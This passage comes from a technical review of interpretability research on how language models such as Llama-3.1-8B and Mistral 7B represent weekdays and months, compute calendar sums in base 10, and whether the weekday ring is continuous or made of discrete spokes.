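Researchers have shown by intervention that the circles represent which day or month a question names, but a model that has these circles might not use them to add. In Llama-3.1-8B, where researchers have traced the addition most closely, the model seems to add days and months with the same base-10 method it uses for ordinary numbers. A model could instead add by rotating around the circle. Adding four days to Monday would mean turning four sevenths of the way around the weekday circle, to Friday, and the same turn would work across the end of the week.

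### Two calendar tasks

Engels and colleagues tested three models on the 49 weekday prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", and the 144 month prompts. The prompts combine each day with intervals of one to seven days, and each month with intervals of one to twelve months. They counted an answer as right if the model scored the correct day or month above all the others.

| Model | Weekdays | Months |
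|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 (59%) | 143 of 144 (99%) |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 (63%) | 125 of 144 (87%) |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 (16%) | 10 of 144 (7%) |
| Guessing | 14% | 8% |

GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than guessing on weekday and month sums, so having a circle is not enough to do them. The two larger models failed when the same kind of sum was written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so whatever method they use for the calendar doesn't carry over to remainders in general.

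Mistral and Llama 3 8B make different kinds of errors. Of Mistral's 18 weekday errors, 13 were one day too early, and 17 of its 19 month errors were one month too early. Mistral also got all seven "seven days from" prompts wrong, although moving seven days around the circle leads back to the starting day. This is only weak evidence against rotation, because a model that uses rotation could still turn by the wrong angle for "seven". In Llama 3 8B, 18 of the 20 wrong weekday answers were "Tuesday" or "Thursday", which looks more like a preference for certain names than an arithmetic error.

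### Writing another day onto the circle

To test whether the models use the circles, Engels and colleagues replaced the day in the question without changing the text:

1. Collect the activations at the day token for all the prompts, and keep their first five principal components.
2. Fit a linear probe that maps these five numbers to the day's place on a circle of radius one.
3. Pick a different day, and write its ideal point on the circle into the plane that the probe uses.
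4. Replace everything outside that plane with its average over all the prompts.
5. Let the model finish, and compare the score of the new correct answer with that of the old one.

In symbols, the new activation is

$$x^{*} = \bar{x} + W^{\top}P^{+}\left(c(\alpha') - PW\bar{x}\right)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, $W$ projects onto the five components, $P$ is the probe, $P^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse (which turns a point in the plane back into five components), and $c(\alpha')$ is the new day's point on the circle. Nothing in the formula comes from a run of the model on the new day. All the information about that day is in two numbers.

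The team ran this test on every prompt with every other possible day or month, which gave 294 weekday tests and 1,584 month tests per model. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, writing in the new point had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that named the new day. The effect disappeared after layers 15 to 17. Attention copies the day to the last token in those layers, so later changes at the day token no longer affect the answer.

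Intervening on the circle usually had a larger effect than replacing all five principal components. But the five-component test left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any traces of the original day, while the circle test averaged those traces away. The larger effect therefore doesn't mean that the other three components do harm.

The result also held for the circle that the team had found earlier by clustering sparse autoencoder directions in Mistral. At layer 8, a probe fitted in that circle's plane put the new answer 2.01 points ahead of the old one, compared with 2.58 for the ordinary probe. But the plane from clustering worked better in neighbouring layers. When the researchers used the layer-8 probes at layer 6, the ordinary probe left the two answers with about equal scores, while the probe from clustering put the new answer 2.32 points ahead.

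Finally, the researchers moved the point off the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles at 21 distances from the centre, from zero to twice the circle's radius, and recorded which day scored highest. They conclude from the resulting map that Mistral encodes the day in the angle.

That conclusion is about how the model stores the day and leaves open how it adds. Suppose all answers had equal scores at the centre of the plane, and each answer's score rose in proportion to the distance moved in its own direction. The highest-scoring answer would then depend only on the angle, even if the model performed no rotation.

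The main patching test has the same limit. For example, in the question "What month is six months after August?", the patch might replace August's point with March's. A model that rotates half a circle from March would answer September. A model that looks up March as month 3, adds 6 and names month 9 would also answer September. The patch shows that two coordinates are enough to set the starting month for the later layers, and both methods need that information.

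### A circle for the answer

The answer's representation was harder to find. It forms at the last token of the prompt, where the first two principal components show no obvious circle. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that predicts Mistral's layer-25 activations from the starting day and the interval, both treated as categorical variables. The part of the activations that the regression did not predict formed a clear circle in the order of the correct answers.

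A sum of one effect for the starting day and one for the interval can't produce this circle, because the position of the answer depends on the two in combination, through products such as $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$. So the model has combined them by layer 25. The team also checked the ten attention heads with the most influence on the answer. Before layer 25, their outputs depended almost entirely on the two inputs taken separately, which suggests that the heads copy the inputs and the MLPs combine them.

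Engels and colleagues suggest that the MLPs may use trigonometry, either by the "Clock" method or by a related one called "Pizza", which works from the average of two points on a circle, but they didn't test this. A circle of answers would also appear if the model found the answer in some other way and then produced a representation of that day, since the representations of the days already lie in a circle.

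### Steering along the curve of answers

Wurgaft and colleagues examined the answer circle in Llama-3.1-8B, using the smooth curve (a spline) that they had fitted through the average activation for each answer at the last token of layer 28. They built a second curve from the model's outputs. For each question they recorded the probability of each day, plus one combined probability for all other tokens, and averaged these lists over questions with the same answer. They measured the distance between two lists $p$ and $q$ by the Hellinger distance

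$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left\|\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\right\|$$

The output averages also form a loop in calendar order, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to that day's neighbours.

If the two curves have the same shape up to scale, distances along one should be proportional to distances along the other, a property called isometry. The table compares distances along the activation curve with straight-line distances. It also shows how far the outputs deviated from the output curve when the researchers steered the model from one answer to another, either along the activation curve or in a straight line.

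| | Weekdays: curve | Weekdays: straight line | Months: curve | Months: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distance along the output curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Departure from the output curve during steering | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 1.09 |

The correlation of 0.99 is unsurprising, because any two closed loops with the same order and fairly even spacing would score highly. For weekdays, each curve depends on seven averages, and the researchers added interpolated points between them before computing the correlation. The low correlations for straight-line distance are more surprising. On a flat circle, straight-line distance has a correlation of about 0.98 with distance around the circle, so a value of 0.53 suggests that the month loop bends through many more than two directions.

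Each steering path had 50 steps, and the results are averages over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved through the days in order, such as Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday. Along the straight line, it often jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of the path, the combined probability of all unrelated tokens sometimes exceeded that of any single day.

Part of this contrast follows from how the curve is constructed. The spline passes exactly through every average, so a path along it from Monday to Thursday goes through the typical activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, and the straight line doesn't. Steering along the curve also changes only 64 principal components, while straight-line steering changes the whole activation. That difference should matter little here, because the 49 weekday prompts vary in at most 48 directions and the 84 month prompts in at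 most 83, so 64 components hold nearly all the variation.

The researchers also ran a reverse test, which makes it harder to argue that they put the curve in by hand. They chose a path along the output curve and used an optimiser to find activations that would produce those outputs, starting it from a straight line. The paths it found were closer to the fitted curve than straight lines were, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.75 against 0.32 for months.

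The experiments are good evidence that a position on the answer curve controls the output probabilities. They show little about how the model reached the answer, because layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model. Wurgaft and colleagues list as a limitation that they changed the output directly and didn't manipulate any intermediate quantity.

They also found a case that needs two coordinates. In Llama 3.1 70B, they let the number of days to add run up to 20 and sorted the averages by the size of that number. The averages formed a series of rings that together resemble a curved cylinder, and the model was less certain of its answers on the rings for larger numbers. On this surface, one coordinate gives the day and the other tracks uncertainty.

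### Finding where the sum happens

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the computation that performs addition in Llama-3.1-8B. They used questions about weekdays, months and hours, with intervals of up to two full cycles, and ordinary additions of numbers from 1 to 100.

The researchers first used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a small subspace until swapping its contents between two prompts has a chosen effect. If the subspace is meant to hold the starting month, copying its contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October. They trained subspaces for the starting value, the interval and the answer, all at the last token.

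For weekdays, swapping the starting day or the interval had the intended effect in more than 98% of test pairs just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after this MLP, these swaps became much less reliable, while swapping the answer worked 98% of the time. The researchers found evidence for the same layer with months, hours and ordinary addition. The weekday percentages may overstate how well the method works, because the model answered only 70 of the 98 weekday questions correctly and the researchers built thousands of training and test pairs from those 70.

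They then looked for the answer circle at this point, using the probe method of Engels and colleagues. At the last token, the circle didn't appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had become available. This is only modest evidence that the circle is absent at layer 18, because the probe uses just five principal components, and in Mistral the answer circle became visible only after a regression had removed the effects of the inputs.

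### Same month, different sums

A better test uses two sums that lead to the same month. If the months are numbered from 1, two months after January is 1 + 2 = 3, and three months after December is 12 + 3 = 15. Both are March, so they are the same point on a circle of twelve months even though 3 and 15 are different numbers.

Feucht and colleagues copied the answer's subspace at layer 18 from month questions into ordinary addition prompts. When the source was "six months after August", the model tended to output 14, the sum of 6 and August's number, 8. Across all month questions, it output the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too high. Sums such as 3 and 15, which stand for the same month, led to different outputs, and the swap never made any month name more likely. The model output the correct sum 63% of the time even when the source was a question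 it had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October".

The swap also worked in the other direction. When the researchers copied the contents from "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer February. At layer 18, at least 40% of these swaps gave the predicted answer in each of the three calendar tasks. For months, the success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy.

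These results are hard to explain if layer 18 contains only a position on the year's circle, since 3 and 15 would have the same position. They support the view that the model first adds and later converts the sum to a month.

### Twenty-eight neurons

The researchers also found neurons that contribute to the sum. They selected the layer-18 neurons whose output vectors lay largely in the answer subspace for ordinary addition. This gave 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that MLP. Using the same threshold, they found 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the 28.

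The table gives the model's accuracy when the researchers set these neurons to zero, and when they set all the other neurons in the layer-18 MLP to zero instead. The calendar rows cover intervals of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons at zero | All others at zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
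| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons matter for all four tasks. But without them the model still gets far more answers right than it would by guessing, so it must have other ways of reaching some answers, which the experiment doesn't identify.

Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. These are much the same periods as in the helix for ordinary numbers. The periods of 5 and 10 suggest that the model isn't calculating within a twelve-month cycle. A calculation within that cycle could use a period of 2, because adding twelve doesn't change whether a number is odd or even. A period of 5 wouldn't help, because it puts 3 and 15 at different points although both are March.

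The neurons can add because each neuron in this kind of MLP computes two numbers from its input, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them. In the hours task, one neuron's gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its up value responds when the interval is one more than a multiple of five, so the neuron responds to particular combinations of hour and interval. All the neurons with the same period write into the same plane, and their outputs add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum. For "four hours after 18:00", the period-5 and period-10 neurons both point to 2, which is the remainder when 22 is divided by 5 or by 10.

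The model adds using circles that repeat every five or ten steps, in line with the decimal system, rather than the weekday or month circles.

To test whether these circles affect the answers, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for them only on ordinary additions, then used the probes to steer the model on the calendar tasks. Setting the circles to a chosen sum usually moved the average answer to the matching day, month or hour. But they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and the answers to some prompts, including "three months after January", barely changed. The steering is therefore weaker evidence than the swaps, which used activations of normal size.

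### Where the base-10 account is weakest

Weekdays fit the account less well than months do. When the team copied weekday sums into additions, the outputs were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. When they steered with the probes, the results were most consistent if they counted Saturday as 0. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10. The weekday steering changed only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, where 0 and 10 share the same position. This doesn't explain why Monday would be 5. English speakers often use numbers for months, as in dates, but have no single agreed numbering for the days of the week, which could be why months give the cleaner result.

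Llama-3.1-8B's errors offer some independent evidence that it doesn't calculate by rotating around the month circle. If it did, three months after November should be no harder than three months after June. The model answered every question correctly when the starting month's number plus the interval was 12 or less. When the sum was above 12, its accuracy was about 67% for intervals of up to twelve months. Those questions also had larger intervals, 8.3 months on average against 4.3, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, perfect accuracy up to December suggests that the year has a beginning and an end in this calculation.

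### How the findings fit together

The interventions changed different parts of the process, and their results don't conflict.

| Experiment | Model | Where the change was made | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular patching | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Day or month token, early layers | The circle is enough to carry the starting day or month |
| Swaps between month questions and additions | Llama-3.1-8B | Last token, around layer 18 | The model has a sum that it hasn't yet converted to a month |
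| Setting neurons to zero | Llama-3.1-8B | MLP of layer 18 | Calendar sums and ordinary addition share neurons |
| Steering along the answer curve | Llama-3.1-8B | Last token, layer 28 | Position on the curve sets the output probabilities |

Llama-3.1-8B probably calculates with months in four steps: it represents the starting month on a circle at that month's token, attention brings the month and the interval to the last token, the MLP in layer 18 adds them as numbers, and later layers place the answer on a circle again. The circles in the first and last steps affect the answer, even though the addition doesn't rotate them.

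This sequence has two unexplained steps. The first is converting a month's place on the year's circle to a number. In the patching experiment of Engels and colleagues, the model still answered correctly when later layers received only the circle. If Llama 3 8B adds in base 10 as Llama-3.1-8B does, something must turn a circle of twelve steps into circles of five and ten. No linear map can do this, because a linear map can only stretch or flatten the twelve-step circle. The MLPs at the month token could do it, and Engels and colleagues found that MLPs there contribute to the answer. The second unexplained step is converting 14 to February, which Feucht and colleagues observed but didn't analyse.

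The base-10 evidence comes from one model, and Feucht and colleagues caution that others may work differently. They also didn't test questions that count backwards, such as "what month is four months before July?". Mistral 7B might still add by rotation, since its circle of answers at layer 25 is compatible with both rotation and base-10 addition. Comparing questions that have the same answer but different sums could distinguish the two methods in Mistral 7B too.

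## Is there anything between one weekday and the next?

The activations for Monday and Tuesday are measured points, but researchers add the curve between them. If a position partway along the curve stands for something, such as Monday night or a guess that today is either Monday or Tuesday, the angle is a real variable and the weekdays lie along one continuous dimension. Otherwise, the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, and the angle is just a convenient way to label them.

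Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, call the first view the continuous manifold assumption. For it to hold, they require that some inputs naturally produce the in-between activations and that those activations affect the rest of the model as in-between values should. English has no word for a day between Monday and Tuesday, so anyone testing the assumption first has to guess what such a value would be.

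### The case for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues raised the doubt themselves, because in their plots the days sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours except the occasional word such as "weekend". They therefore gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for all seven days, and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane in which the plain day names vary most. The early version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the late version closer to the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects.

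The shifts go in the directions expected if the week is represented continuously, but the seven days may not be independent evidence. If "very early" turns the whole ring, all seven days move together, and the turn has an even chance of going in the expected direction. All four phrases would turn the ring the expected way by chance one time in 16. The test also didn't check whether the model uses the shifts.

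The other argument comes from steering. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B's activation along their fitted curve at layer 28, probability shifted smoothly from each day to the next. Bhalla and colleagues also saw a smooth change between Wednesday and Thursday at layer 19.

Two discrete states can produce the same smooth change. Suppose Monday's score is 4 points above Tuesday's at one end of a path and 4 points below it at the other, and the difference changes evenly along the way. If we consider only these two days, Monday's probability is 98% at the start, 88% a quarter of the way along, 50% in the middle and 12% at three quarters. The probability changes gradually even though the model has no state for anything between Monday and Tuesday. Scores may well behave roughly like this close to the output, where few layers remain to reshape the activation.

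### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues therefore steered much earlier, at layer 2. They used 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train.", each in seven versions, one for each day, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activation for each day. To move a sentence to another position on the curve, they subtracted the true day's average from the activation at the weekday token and added the chosen point, as Gurnee and colleagues had done to change the character count. They then measured how the output probabilities and the layer-28 activation changed at the full stop.

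The test used plain sentences rather than questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" because such questions force the model to choose a day. Weekday names receive 74% of the next-token probability after these questions, but only 2% after the plain sentences.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, so the total change rose in seven steps. On a continuous ring, equal moves should have roughly equal effects. The layer-28 activations showed the same pattern, so the steps don't come only from turning scores into probabilities. The difference between the slow change near days and the fast change between them also grew from layer to layer.

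The team repeated the experiment on the weekday questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used. Steering the day in the question at layer 2 again gave a stepwise change, while steering the answer at layer 28 gave a smooth one. Both results can be right, because the two interventions act at different tokens as well as different layers.

A second measurement uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every coordinate of the layer-28 activation with respect to every coordinate of the layer-2 activation:

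$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial\,(\text{layer 28})_i}{\partial\,(\text{layer 2})_j}, \qquad \|J\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2}$$

The norm $\|J\|_F$ summarises how strongly small changes in any direction affect the later layer. Gupta and colleagues rely on earlier findings that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect. Low sensitivity around the whole ring would suggest that activations everywhere on it are of the kind the model normally produces.

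They computed the norm on a grid from the centre of the ring out to 1.6 times its radius. The norm had seven minima, one at each day. The low regions continued beyond the ring like the spokes of a wheel, with more sensitive regions between them.

The table shows how many times more sensitive the later layer is to changes made between days than to changes made at the days. A value of 1 means no difference.

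| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the space of the seven days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large contrast is along the ring, and it matches the staircase. The argument about natural activations depends more on the last row, where the contrast is 12% in Llama-3.1-8B and almost nothing in GPT-2 XL. So there is good evidence in two models that later layers respond mainly to which day is nearest, and weaker evidence that the activations between days are not natural ones. Gupta and colleagues say researchers don't yet know what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. They also acknowledge that a different curve through the same seven averages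 might have given lower sensitivity between the days.

Another worry is that the steps come from the seven weekday tokens in the model's output vocabulary. Moving around the ring changes the scores of those tokens a great deal, even when their probabilities are tiny. When the researchers removed the weekday tokens from the output, the overall change became much smaller, but a seven-step pattern remained. The pattern also appeared in random sets of other tokens, so the weekday tokens amplify it but don't fully explain it.

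The input tokens are harder to rule out as an explanation for the steps. At layer 2, an activation is still close to the vector for the word the model has just processed, and identifying that word is useful to the model. Steps might then appear between any two words, including words for quantities that vary continuously. Running the same test on neighbouring numbers would help to show whether the steps are specific to weekdays or common to words in general.

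### Does the angle tell the time?

If the ring tracked time continuously through the week, each day would span about 51°, with noon at its centre and midnight about 26° to either side. Gupta and colleagues tested this by reading the activation at the weekday token in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}.", with 22 clock times and all seven days.

The angle moved in the direction that Engels and colleagues reported, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. But it never moved more than 6.30°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Even if late Monday and early Tuesday both moved the full 6.30° towards each other, more than 31° of the ring would stay empty between them.

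Control phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", shifted the angle by similar amounts. All of them had the same number of tokens as the phrases about time. The small shifts may therefore be a side effect of adding almost any description to the sentence.

The activations clearly encode the hour, but not along the weekday ring. The direction along which the activations varied most reflected the hour almost entirely, and it was nearly perpendicular to the weekday plane, at 88°. Of the variation between the averages for different hours, 99.8% lay outside that plane. Llama-3.1-8B thus seems to represent the day and the hour as two separate quantities. Engels and colleagues used Mistral 7B, so the effect could still be larger in that model.

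To test whether position on the ring affects the hour the model predicts, the researchers used 84 prompts that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They added up the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time and took the average hour on a 24-hour circle. Then they moved the weekday activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day. For comparison, they also moved it the same distance in a random direction and along the difference between "late" and "early" phrases, after removing that difference's component along the ring.

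| Direction of the move | Change in predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring | Under 0.02 hours |
| Random | Under 0.03 hours |
| Off the ring, towards "early" | 1.8 hours earlier |
| Off the ring, towards "late" | 1.1 hours later |

If the ring were a week-long clock, moving halfway from Wednesday to Thursday would shift the predicted time by twelve hours, from Wednesday noon to midnight. The predicted time changed by about a minute. Off-ring pushes of this size at the same token can change the predicted hour, which makes the null result more convincing.

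### Where uncertainty goes

A position between two days could instead mean that the model is unsure which of them is right. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording had five levels, from always the first day and never the second to never the first and always the second. The two days in each prompt were one, two or three days apart. The researchers recorded the angle of the layer-28 activation at the final full stop and its distance from the centre of the ring.

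A model could represent an even split between two days as their average. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a perfect circle, that average is halfway between the two days in angle, but closer to the centre than either day. It is 10% closer for neighbouring days, 38% for days two apart and 78% for days three apart.

The activations instead formed two groups, one along each day's spoke. As the wording became less certain, they moved inwards along one spoke, and as it began to favour the other day, most of them appeared on that day's spoke and moved outwards again. For an even split, their distance from the centre was 21 to 27% shorter than for a firm statement, but their angle didn't move towards the midpoint between the two days. Five other sets of prompts, including some with percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

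The researchers analysed the groups separately because the mean of two groups falls between them even if no activation is there.

The evidence for separate spokes is mixed. The typical activation was about 0.2 of a day's spacing from the nearest spoke, for firm and uncertain statements alike. This shows that uncertainty doesn't change the angle, but it is weak evidence that the spokes are narrow, because angles scattered evenly around the ring would give 0.25 if the distance is measured to the nearest of all seven spokes. The separate groups are better evidence of narrow spokes, but they are clear only for days two or three apart, and the groups for neighbouring days overlap too much to separate cleanly.

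In ordinary web text, too, the gaps between days were largely empty once the researchers removed the part of each context's effect that shifts all seven days the same way.

The weekday activations may still have a continuous coordinate, but it would run along seven spokes that meet at a centre, one for each day. Together the spokes have an intrinsic dimension of one, just as a circle does. Position along a spoke would measure how strongly the text indicates that day, and the day itself would be one of seven discrete values. This resembles the cone in GPT-2, where distance from the centre reflects how strongly the weekday feature is active.

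### Quantities that do have values in between

Weekdays are a poor case for testing continuity because the concept has only seven values. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave continuously varying concepts, such as colour, to future work. For those concepts, researchers can write prompts for in-between values and check whether interpolated activations resemble the real ones those prompts produce.

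Bhalla and colleagues collected activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for 150 temperatures, in sentences such as "Today it's 60 degrees Fahrenheit outside". They did the same for about 900 hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on a screen. The activations for temperatures lay along a line, while those for colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface. Hue varied around the bowl and lightness was another dimension, so colour needs at least two coordinates.

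To steer, they divided each range into five to ten bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and moved in small straight steps from one average to the next. They tracked the next-word probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" for temperature, and of colour names from "red" to "purple" for colour. The probabilities changed smoothly in both cases.

This fits a continuous representation, but the same procedure also gave a smooth change between Wednesday and Thursday. If weekdays are seven discrete states, smooth outputs under layer-19 steering can't distinguish a continuous concept from a discrete one. The colour and temperature data have an advantage because each bin covers many real values. A researcher could measure how far the interpolated point for 60 degrees is from the actual activation for that temperature.

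The clearest check on in-between points comes from video rather than language, because anyone can look at the picture and see whether an intermediate activation stands for an intermediate position. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a car driving in a valley, where the car's position varies continuously. They fitted a curve through the network's activations and moved along it between two positions. The frames the network generated from these activations showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they followed a straight line instead, the car became blurred or its position became ambiguous.

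In the closest equivalent for language models, *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The researchers call the model's implicit estimate of the mean and spread its belief. The mean can take any value and no single token in the prompt states it, so this case avoids the worry about separate words.

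They varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 while holding the standard deviation at 100. The activations formed a smooth, curved path. Varying the standard deviation with the mean fixed gave a second path, so the full set of beliefs needs two coordinates.

The team also trained a linear probe to recognise each of the nine means. Probes for neighbouring means pointed in similar directions, and the researchers could approximate the probe for 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. We would not expect this to work for unrelated categories such as cats and horses. The result is evidence that the directions for reading the mean vary continuously, which is slightly different from showing that the activations do.

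Steering gave a more direct test because the correct result for an in-between value is known. A belief halfway between those with means of 300 and 700 should produce a bell curve centred on 500 with the same spread. When Sarfati and colleagues moved last-layer activations in a straight line, the predictions reached a mean of 500 but were much too widely spread. The spread stayed close to 100 when they followed the curve instead. A version based on the probes also kept the spread nearly constant, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

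This is better evidence for meaningful in-between points than any we have for weekdays, although it comes from a narrow numerical task. The steering took place at the last layer, so it has the same weakness as late steering on the weekday ring, and a test at an early layer could still show steps.

A model that has a continuous curve of beliefs can also leave that curve when the evidence changes. In another experiment, the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest had a mean of 700. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value, but their spread first widened and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. The activations left the curve of fixed spread on the way from one belief to the other, somewhat as the weekday activations moved towards the centre when the text didn't make the day clear.

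## How much do the layer and the prompts change the answer?

To measure the dimension of the weekday circle, a researcher has to choose a layer, a token, a set of prompts, a way of averaging, a range of values and a projection. Each choice can change the result, and some change it more than switching models does.

### The layer

The circles that Engels and colleagues plotted for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were missing at some layers. The models may still have represented the day or month there, because a circle disappears from a plot of the top two principal components whenever something else varies more. In these prompts, the number of days or months to add was also a large source of variation.

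The plane that contains the circle can also change from layer to layer. In the patching tests on Mistral described earlier, the ordinary circular probe fitted at layer 8 failed at layer 6, where it left the original answer 0.029 points ahead of the new one. The plane from the sparse autoencoder clusters still worked at layer 6.

The method replaces everything outside the plane with its average. If that erased the day and left nothing in its place that later layers could use as a day, the gap between the two answers, averaged over all pairs of days, would be zero. The ordinary probe's average gap is 0.029, which is very close to zero, so its plane at layer 6 carried almost nothing that later layers could use as a day.

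Both planes contain a circle at layer 8, so dimension doesn't explain this failure. One possible reason is that the ordinary probe learned from 49 nearly identical prompts and used whatever separated the days at that layer, whereas the autoencoder learned its directions from over a billion tokens of text. The comparison covers only one task in one model, but it shows that a good circular fit at one layer doesn't guarantee that the same plane works two layers away.

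A circle can also remain readable after the model stops using it. In Mistral and Llama 3 8B, attention copies the day to the last token in layers 15 to 17. After that, changing the day at its own token has little effect on the answer. Gupta and colleagues took measurements before and after this copying in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?".

| | Token naming the day | Position of the answer |
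|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading the day at layer 2 | 100% | 12% (chance is 14%) |
| Accuracy of reading the day later | Stays at 100% | Passes 80% only at layer 18 |
| Success of steering to another day | About 70% up to layer 14, zero by layer 22 | Zero until layer 18, 83% by layer 31 |

At layer 25, then, a researcher could measure a clear circle at the weekday token that no longer affects the answer.

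### The token

The weekday ring can nearly disappear in activations taken a few tokens after the weekday. Gupta and colleagues found that, in web text, the ring at layer 28 shrank to about a tenth of its radius at these later tokens. Variance grows with the square of the radius, so the ring's variance fell to about a hundredth. PCA would be unlikely to reveal the ring there unless the other variation shrank as well.

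Some values also take up several tokens. Tiblias and colleagues read each time of day at its last token, which for "19:37" holds the minutes. When they added noise there, the models' accuracy hardly changed, probably because the hour was usually enough to answer the question and the noise didn't affect it. Dates such as "the 16th of January" end in the month, so the day of the month comes from earlier tokens.

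The shape was clearest at the date token in the early layers. It also appeared at the end of the prompt and at the answer, but in deeper layers and with a noticeably worse fit. A study that reports results only from the end of the prompt may therefore understate how orderly the model's representation of the date was.

### The prompts

Engels and colleagues used weekday and month prompts that were very similar to one another. Tiblias and colleagues measured the similarity between pairs of prompts with BERTScore, on which identical texts score 1. The average was 0.96 for the prompts of Engels and colleagues, and 0.80 to 0.85 for those of Tiblias and colleagues. Uniform prompts make a circle easier to see because little else varies, but they provide less evidence that the circle would appear in other text.

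Varying another quantity in the prompts can move the ring out of the first two components. In Gupta and colleagues' sentences with a clock time and a weekday, the first component corresponded to the hour and explained 19.5% of the variance. The weekday ring lay in the second and third components, which explained 13.5% and 11.5%. A plot of the first two components would have shown the hour against only one of the ring's two dimensions.

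The dimension itself increases if both quantities belong to the concept. Tiblias and colleagues wrote prompts about events with a starting date and a duration, and recovered a surface with one coordinate for each. They used both labels to fit the surface, but the fit was far better with the true labels (scores of 2.2 to 2.6) than with shuffled ones (about 0.5).

The question at the end of the prompt also affects the result. As described earlier, the same dates formed a circle when the question was who came first and separate clusters when it was about the season. A measurement taken at the end of the prompt therefore captures a representation of the date that the model has already adapted to that question.

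Tiblias and colleagues also kept only prompts that the model had answered correctly. The filter is reasonable, but the resulting shape describes the model only when it answers correctly. Most of their models answered no better than chance, so the filter removed a large share of the prompts.

### One weekday in thousands of contexts

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the ring in ordinary text. They took 49,678 excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They used 16,879 of them to find the ring's plane at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, then projected the other 32,799 onto it.

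The activations for each weekday were widely scattered. Their typical (root-mean-square) distance from that day's centre was 0.65 times the ring's radius, while the centres of neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, which gave seven versions with the same preceding text. They then subtracted the average of the seven representations from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the days formed seven separate clusters.

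We can write the activation for day $d$ in context $c$ as

$$x_{d,c} = r_d + s_c + e_{d,c}$$

where $r_d$ is the day's place on the ring, $s_c$ is a shift that the context gives to all seven days, and $e_{d,c}$ is whatever remains. Squaring the two scatter figures gives 0.42 and 0.05, so the common shift accounts for roughly seven eighths of the variance within a day in this plane. Context mostly moved the whole ring, and changed its size somewhat, but hardly turned it.

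Averaging over templates hides this shift. If every day appears in the same templates, even just two or three, $s_c$ adds the same amount to each day's centroid, and subtracting the overall mean removes it exactly. The seven centroids can therefore look very tidy even though single activations are spread over much of the plane.

Averaging natural text is less reliable because each day appears in different contexts. A scatter of 0.65 radii would leave each day's centroid off by about 0.15 radii with 20 excerpts per day, and by about 0.07 with 100. More text doesn't remove errors caused by subject matter, such as Saturday appearing more often in sentences about sport.

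Scatter would raise the estimate from a nearest-neighbour estimator applied to single activations. Even with only the two coordinates of the plane, the activations for each day would form a filled patch, so the estimate would be close to two instead of one. In the full activation, $s_c$ can vary in as many directions as the contexts do, which could push the estimate towards the ten or more reported for ordinary text.

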